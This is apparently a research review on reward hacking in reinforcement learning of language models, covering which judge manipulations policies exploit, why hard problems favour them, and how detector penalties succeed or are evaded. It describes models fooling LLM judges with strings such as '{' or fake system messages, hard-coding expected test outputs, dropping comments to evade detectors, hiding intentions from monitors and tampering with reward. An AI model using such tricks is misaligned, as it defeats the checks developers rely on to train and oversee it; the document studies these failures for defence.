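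Not all other detectors need the reasoning. In tests by Quan and colleagues, removing it lowered the AUROC of Qwen 3.5 Flash from 0.977 to 0.950, left GPT-5 Nano's unchanged at 0.816, and raised Qwen3.5-4B's from 0.779 to 0.849. The reasoning had apparently misled that smaller model. None of the three did well with the reasoning alone.

Neither study of command-line tasks held out a family of exploits from training. Belenky and colleagues kept the test tasks separate from the training tasks, but the same kinds of exploit could appear in both. Their AUROC of 0.947 therefore measures how well the detector handles new tasks, not new manipulations.

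Training can also change reasoning more easily than any other part of a record. A policy that loses reward when it is flagged can stop mentioning the exploit and still carry it out. It is harder for the policy to drop commands that the exploit needs. The version of the small detector that was given no reasoning relied mostly on commands, and the hacks it caught often included searching for the verifier or reading its contents. An agent usually has to inspect an unfamiliar verifier before exploiting it, but a policy that learned the exploit in training can skip the inspection.

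## Whether a model in training acts like an adaptive attacker

The four views also differ on how much of a threat a policy poses to a defense. The attackers that broke most published defenses targeted those defenses from the start, while a policy can exploit only the manipulations it happens to produce. A defense that a deliberate attacker could break might therefore last through a training run. But training also changes what the policy writes, so the policy can become a stronger attacker as training continues.

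### Exposure

In November 2026, Lyu and colleagues tested whether a developer can predict which manipulation a policy will exploit. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on math problems with a judge's verdict as the only reward. Each training step used 256 responses. For each family of manipulations, they calculated how many accepted manipulations to expect per step at the start of training:

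exposure = 256 × propensity × false-positive rate.

The propensity is the share of the starting policy's responses in the family, and the false-positive rate is how often the judge accepts a single string from that family. Suppose 2.13% of the policy's responses contain the claim that its "advanced algorithms" have confirmed the answer, and the judge accepts this claim 61% of the time. The exposure is 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61, or about 3.3. If 0.59% of responses contain the claim that theorems prove the answer, and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, the exposure is about 1.4. A developer who tested only the judge would worry more about the theorem claim, but the policy should discover the algorithm claim first.

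Only 19 of the original policy's 174,760 responses were manipulations from any of the 14 families in the study. Even a judge that accepted every manipulation would have rewarded about eight in a run of 300 steps. So Lyu and colleagues made manipulations more frequent before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the policy on its own correct answers, with some replaced by manipulations. Each family made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these shares across three starting policies so that a family's frequency did not depend on how well it fooled the judge.

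They then ran 36 training runs with seven judges. A family counted as exploited once its accepted wrong answers had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive checks. At least one family was exploited in 12 runs. The first family to be exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest false-positive rate in 6 and the highest propensity in 2. No family with an exposure below 1.92 was exploited in any run.

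Because the 14 families had replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, Lyu and colleagues also tried a milder version with only two families, which made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure disagreed with one of its two factors. The table shows one of the two runs for each pair:

| Manipulation | Policy produces it | Judge accepts it | Exposure | Exploited from step |
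|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of advanced algorithms | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | 60 |
| Claim of proof by theorems | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | Never |
| "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | 40 |
| "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | 50 |
| Claim of proof by theorems | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | 60 |
| Fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | Never |

Exposure predicted which family would be exploited first in all six runs. It also predicted roughly when exploitation would begin, because a family seems to spread only after several hundred responses using it have been rewarded, and exposure measures how quickly those responses start to accumulate.

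These results support the idea that a policy is a weaker opponent than someone searching for the grader's flaws. A deliberate attacker would choose the string that the judge accepts most often, whereas the policy began with whatever it already produced often enough for training to reinforce.

### Hard problems

All exploitation happened on hard problems, which the original policy had solved in only one or two of eight attempts. In 7 of 12 matched pairs of runs, a family was exploited on the hard problems but none on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. Some families did not spread on easy problems despite exposures of up to 9.4.

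The explanation lies in how GRPO compares responses. In this version, the training step divides each reward's distance from the group's average by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training reinforces the response. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight, each accepted response gets an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / (8q)).

An accepted response has an advantage of 1.62 when the judge accepts two of the eight responses and 0.72 when it accepts five. The vulnerable judges initially accepted about a fifth of the responses to hard problems and nearly two-thirds of those to easy ones, so an accepted manipulation received about 2.6 times as much reinforcement on the hard problems.

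A manipulation also has to do better than the policy's ordinary responses. A string that the judge accepts 61% of the time does far better than an honest attempt at a hard problem, but no better than one at an easy problem. On easy problems, the reinforcement from acceptances roughly cancels out the penalty from rejections. When Lyu and colleagues accounted for this effect, their AUROC for predicting whether a family would be exploited rose from 0.974 to 0.993.

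The hard and easy problems came from partly different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap. But Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found a similar effect in programming. Their policy could pass by redefining the function that ran the tests. It ended up doing so in every run on hard problems but in only 60% of runs on easy ones, where it started an average of 70 steps later.

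Easier problems therefore offer some protection against manipulations that nobody has identified, but the protection is limited because developers also want policies to learn from problems that are still too hard for them. The order of the problems also matters. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (*SimHack*, 2026) analyzed 325 training runs on programming problems and found that moving from easy problems to hard ones made hacking worse. They built a simulator to compare orders, and the order it selected let the policy train for almost twice as long before hacking became dominant.

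### Patching one manipulation

Lyu and colleagues also tested what happens when a developer patches the judge. They repeated four of their runs with a rule that rejected one family outright, and recorded their predictions before training began. Predictions based on exposure correctly identified the first exploited family in three of the four runs, while those based on the false-positive rate did so in none.

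In two of the runs, they blocked the family that fooled the judge most often. The policy had not exploited that family first in the original runs, and blocking it did not change which family the policy exploited first. In the other two runs, they blocked the family that the policy had originally exploited first. The policy exploited another family instead, and exploitation began only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other.

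The failed prediction was that fake system messages would spread next. They had the next-highest exposure, but the judge accepted them only 30% of the time, compared with 26% for the policy's ordinary responses. Because they had almost no advantage, a family with slightly lower exposure spread instead.

This is a serious problem for repairing a grader one manipulation at a time. A developer who starts with the judge's worst flaw may fix one that the policy would not have exploited first, and even fixing the right flaw may delay exploitation only briefly. However, the fine-tuning had taught the policy 14 manipulations, so it always had a substitute available. A policy that had found only one by chance might need much longer to find another. The experiment also patched only one family of manipulations per run, while the repair loops described earlier patch many before training starts. When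 the judge was xVerify, which accepted each of the 14 strings on at most 0.4% of problems, the policy did not exploit it in any of its six runs.

### Later takeovers

Exposure predicts which family the policy exploits first, but not what happens afterward. In one run in the table, "{" began spreading at step 40, but "Thought process:" began spreading at step 50 and had replaced it by the end of training. In the other run with the same pair, the second string took over 130 steps after the first.

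At the start of these runs, the judge accepted about a fifth of the policy's responses, so both strings did better than average and the more frequent one spread faster. Once "{" made up most of each group, the average response was a manipulation that the judge accepted more than half the time, so only a string that fooled the judge more often could still spread. In six runs a second family later took over, and in all six it had a higher false-positive rate than the first.

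So a policy starts with the manipulations it happens to produce and can then move toward the ones that work best, which makes it more like a deliberate attacker later in training. But it can move only to strings it still produces. In the run with the two false claims, the judge accepted the theorems more often than the algorithms, but the theorems disappeared from the policy's responses before they could become dominant.

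Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, studied how a policy responded to a longer series of patches. The policy wrote plans for profiting under simulated regulations, such as airline ticket rules, and another language model worked out the results and scored them. After each round, the system turned successful exploits into new rules, added these patches to the policy's prompt and gave no reward to plans that broke them. In five environments, this continued for 100 rounds. The best scores came early, but the policy kept finding loopholes to the end. Many later plans followed the wording of a patch but relied on the same underlying trick, often because the patch had banned only one form of it.

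Liu and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with other search methods given the same number of attempts. They removed amendments from 32 real regulations, which reopened old loopholes, and measured what share of the loopholes each method rediscovered. Reinforcement learning found 61%, an evolutionary search 53%, and a single large batch of attempts by the untrained model 54%. On invented regulations with planted loopholes, reinforcement learning did no better than the best of the other methods. Training can therefore search about as well as methods designed for attack, although the untrained model found most of what training found.

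This policy was closer to an adaptive attacker than most policies in training, because it could read the scoring rules and every patch, and its reward favored plans that beat the previous best score. A policy that solves math problems for a judge it can't see gets much less help in manipulating its grader.

### How common manipulations are without seeding

The main uncertainty in the study by Lyu and colleagues is whether real policies are as prone to exploitation as the ones they created. Their three runs without seeding showed no exploitation, but they trained one 1.5B policy for 300 steps on problems with whole-number answers, and their rules recognized only the 14 known families. A larger policy trained for longer could find something else. The policies that discovered "{" and "Thought process:" in the studies by Huang and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues were both larger, and nobody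 had taught them these tricks.

Fine-tuning data can accidentally make a model more prone to hacking. Developers often train a model on responses from other models, some of which may contain hacks. *Countdown-Code* (2026), as Lyu and colleagues note, found that hacking in about 1% of such data was enough for the behavior to return during reinforcement learning. It also found that removing every hacked response before fine-tuning kept hacking near zero throughout the later training. Such filtering requires recognizing the hacks, so it could miss unfamiliar ones.

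AI agents that work with files can also have high propensities without any seeding. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes an early training run in which agents recovered reference solutions from places such as leftover installation files. On one set of tasks, they did this in 12.33% of all attempts and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. Looking through files is a normal part of programming, so an agent is much more likely to come across a leaked solution than a math policy is to answer with a single bracket.

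However, Deng and colleagues found that some policies with higher initial hacking rates took much longer to start hacking in half their responses. The number of responses per problem, the learning rate and the order of problems all changed the timing. Exposure alone may therefore be a poor way to compare different training setups. This doesn't contradict Lyu and colleagues, who mostly compared families within the same run.

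The judge matters as much as the policy, and some newer judges are much harder to fool. Lyu and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B, released in 2026, on the same strings. It accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems and "True" on 0.4%, and rejected the other strings every time. Even with the seeded propensities, these rates would have produced fewer than 0.17 accepted manipulations per step for either string, so they did not train a policy against this judge. But another 2026 model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, accepted "{" on 84.7% of the problems.

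### Detectors as penalties

A developer can also respond to hacking by adding a penalty to the reward when a detector flags a hack. The policy can then avoid the penalty by not hacking or by hacking in a way the detector misses.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, report the most successful use of such a penalty. Their policy, Qwen3-8B, solved programming problems with visible tests that it could not edit. It could cheat by printing the expected outputs or by treating the visible inputs as special cases. Their detector reads the internal numbers that the policy computes while it writes code, and returns a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The reward was

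reward = pass − λ × suspicion,

where pass is 1 if the code passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Without a penalty, 82–91% of the passing solutions were cheats. With λ at 2 or 10, that share fell to 1–5%, and honest passing solutions rose from 5–8% of attempts to 27–32%. The detector also stayed accurate on the policy's new responses. For the main version, the AUROC was 0.95 in the second half of the first 120 steps and 0.98 near step 360. With the larger Qwen3-14B as the policy, the penalty cut the cheating share from 95.9% to 4.0%.

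A weak penalty failed to prevent cheating even though the detector worked. With λ at 0.5, the detector gave cheating solutions an average suspicion of 0.88, which left them with a reward of 0.56. Honest attempts that failed the tests averaged about −0.08, so cheating still earned more whenever the policy couldn't solve the problem. Cheating solutions made up 81% of passes. At λ = 2, the same suspicion score would have given them a reward of −0.76.

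Jiang and colleagues also tried other detectors as penalties. The table shows some of the results with λ at 10, for steps 20 to 120 and then for steps 140 to 240:

| Detector | Cheats among passes, early | Later | Honest passes per attempt, early | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | – | 8.3% | – |
| HackTrace | 1.5% | 0.5% | 30.8% | 24.5% |
| 22 features of the finished code and tests | 2.5% | 1.2% | 34.8% | 33.3% |
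| Word frequencies | 4.7% | 19.8% | 29.0% | 14.6% |

The policy learned to evade the word-frequency detector. By step 240, the detector's AUROC on passing solutions had fallen from 0.96 to 0.14, so it usually scored honest code as more suspicious than cheating code. The policy had mostly stopped writing comments, where it had often named the shortcut. HackTrace, which was not used in that training run, still flagged 96% of the cheats.

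Reading internal states does not seem essential, because the detector with 22 simple features held up just as well. Some of those features check whether the expected outputs appear in the code. A policy that prints the expected outputs can't leave them out as easily as it can delete a comment.

False alarms can do as much harm as evasion. One version of a rival detector penalized honest passing solutions by almost 2 on average, about twice the reward for passing. Over a longer run, the policy submitted code less and less often, and by step 360, 90% of its solutions were empty. Both cheating and honest solutions nearly disappeared. A version of the detector retrained on better labels avoided this collapse.

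HackTrace's success has two limits. First, the prompts told the policy that printing the expected outputs counted as success. With a neutral prompt, shortcuts appeared in only 0.9% of 4,000 attempts, so the experiment shows how to suppress cheating that a developer has encouraged. Second, the policy could use only kinds of cheating that the detector had trained on. In a separate test, Jiang and colleagues left one kind out of the detector's training at a time. The AUROC for the missing kind was 0.992 for printed outputs and 0.999 for special cases, which closely resemble each other, but only 0.764 for tampering with tests. The policy never had a chance to switch to tampering during the training runs.

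### Penalties against unprompted hacking

Penalties did much worse in the study by Wong and colleagues, where hacking emerged without encouragement. They trained the smaller Qwen3-4B ten times under each condition. In the programming environment, most of the trained models still learned to hack, whether the penalty came from a judge or from a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal states.

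Low accuracy doesn't explain why the real detectors let hacks through. Wong and colleagues built artificial detectors that were correct except for random errors 10% or 30% of the time. These suppressed hacking at least as well as the real detectors, even though the real ones had been at least as accurate before training. With 10% random errors, a hack earned an average reward of about 0.8 and an honest attempt about 1.25, and the policy could not raise a hack's chance of escaping detection. A real detector makes its mistakes on particular kinds of response, and training favors those responses. This is strong evidence that a policy can act like an adaptive attacker in the way that matters to a defender, even without intent.

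When the judge was the detector, the policy evaded it in simple ways. The share of hacks with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and the share with labeled printouts of test cases rose from 5% to 21%. Each feature was only weakly related to the judge's mistakes, so the two together probably explain only part of the evasion. The hacks also fooled three judges that had played no role in training, whose accuracy fell by 30% to 34%, compared with 43% for the original judge. Replacing a judge after the policy has learned to fool it may therefore help less than a developer would expect.

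When the penalty came from a probe, the policy first used hacks that the probe already missed. Later, training on the reward alone shifted the policy's internal states so that the probe gave lower scores to the same kind of text.

The contrast with HackTrace probably comes largely from the training data. Jiang and colleagues trained their detector on the same model in the same environment, while the probe that failed was trained on other datasets. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on hacks from three earlier runs in the same environment, it suppressed hacking in new runs too, although the policy's internal states still drifted away from the probe. They tested this probe on somewhat easier problems. A detector therefore works much better if the developer already has examples of how this particular policy hacks, which a developer facing a novel manipulation lacks.

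Better designs helped elsewhere. In a medical chat environment, the policy could earn partial reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. A more sensitive cut-off, easier questions and a stronger judge reduced this behavior to the level of a policy trained without the loophole, and did not lower accuracy. Wong and colleagues discarded responses that the probe flagged instead of penalizing them, which gives the policy less information about what the probe detects. In the programming environment, this prevented the drift in internal states, but the policy could still use hacks that the probe had missed from the start.

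These results fit an earlier finding by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) that penalizing a model for what a monitor sees in its reasoning can train it to hide its intentions while still hacking. The outcome may also depend on chance. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026), a direct penalty from a detector kept reward hacking low in two training runs but failed in a third that differed only in its random seed.

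### Whether removing one hack removes others

A policy would be easier to defend against if training it out of known manipulations also made it less inclined to use unknown ones. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) tested this on models of that time. They trained models in a series of environments that began with flattery and grew more serious. Some went on to tamper with their own reward without being trained to. Retraining them to behave honestly in the early environments made the tampering rarer but did not eliminate it.

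In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) found that a model which learned to hack programming tasks also began to misbehave in unrelated ways, including sabotage. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations then made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

*Shallow Beliefs* (September 2026), a follow-up, reproduced the basic effect. Misbehavior rose when a model began to hack, but not in models that never learned to hack. Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable there, a technique called inoculation prompting, kept its other behavior close to that of models that had never hacked. Training it beforehand on documents that presented hacking as compatible with good behavior did not have this effect, even though the model seemed to adopt the belief. Inoculation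 prompting limits the damage from hacking that developers have failed to prevent, but it does not protect the grader, because the model can still hack throughout training.

Evidence from closely related tasks is more encouraging. In *Countdown-Code*, larger penalties for hacking in an arithmetic game also reduced hacking on two sets of ordinary programming problems, from 38% to 15% and from 14% to 3%. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) adjusted a model's internal states to discourage hacks in programming, and some of the same adjustments reduced hacking in tasks written in ordinary language. But the researchers needed 91 examples of the new tasks to choose the settings, so they could not have done this for an entirely unknown manipulation.

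A penalty can also remove only the part of a behavior that the detector catches. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) used six toy environments in which penalties did not suppress the undetectable form of a hack. The researchers had adjusted the environments in advance to produce this outcome, so the result shows that it can happen but doesn't indicate how often.

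Hacking seems to spread more easily than its removal does. Beigi and colleagues found that a model trained only to flatter users also gamed coding tasks 28.3% of the time, up from 4.2%. Learning one manipulation can make a model more likely to try others that the grader's developers have never seen. A policy that has not yet hacked may be a weak attacker, but one that has hacked for hundreds of training steps is probably stronger, even after the developers have patched every manipulation it was using.
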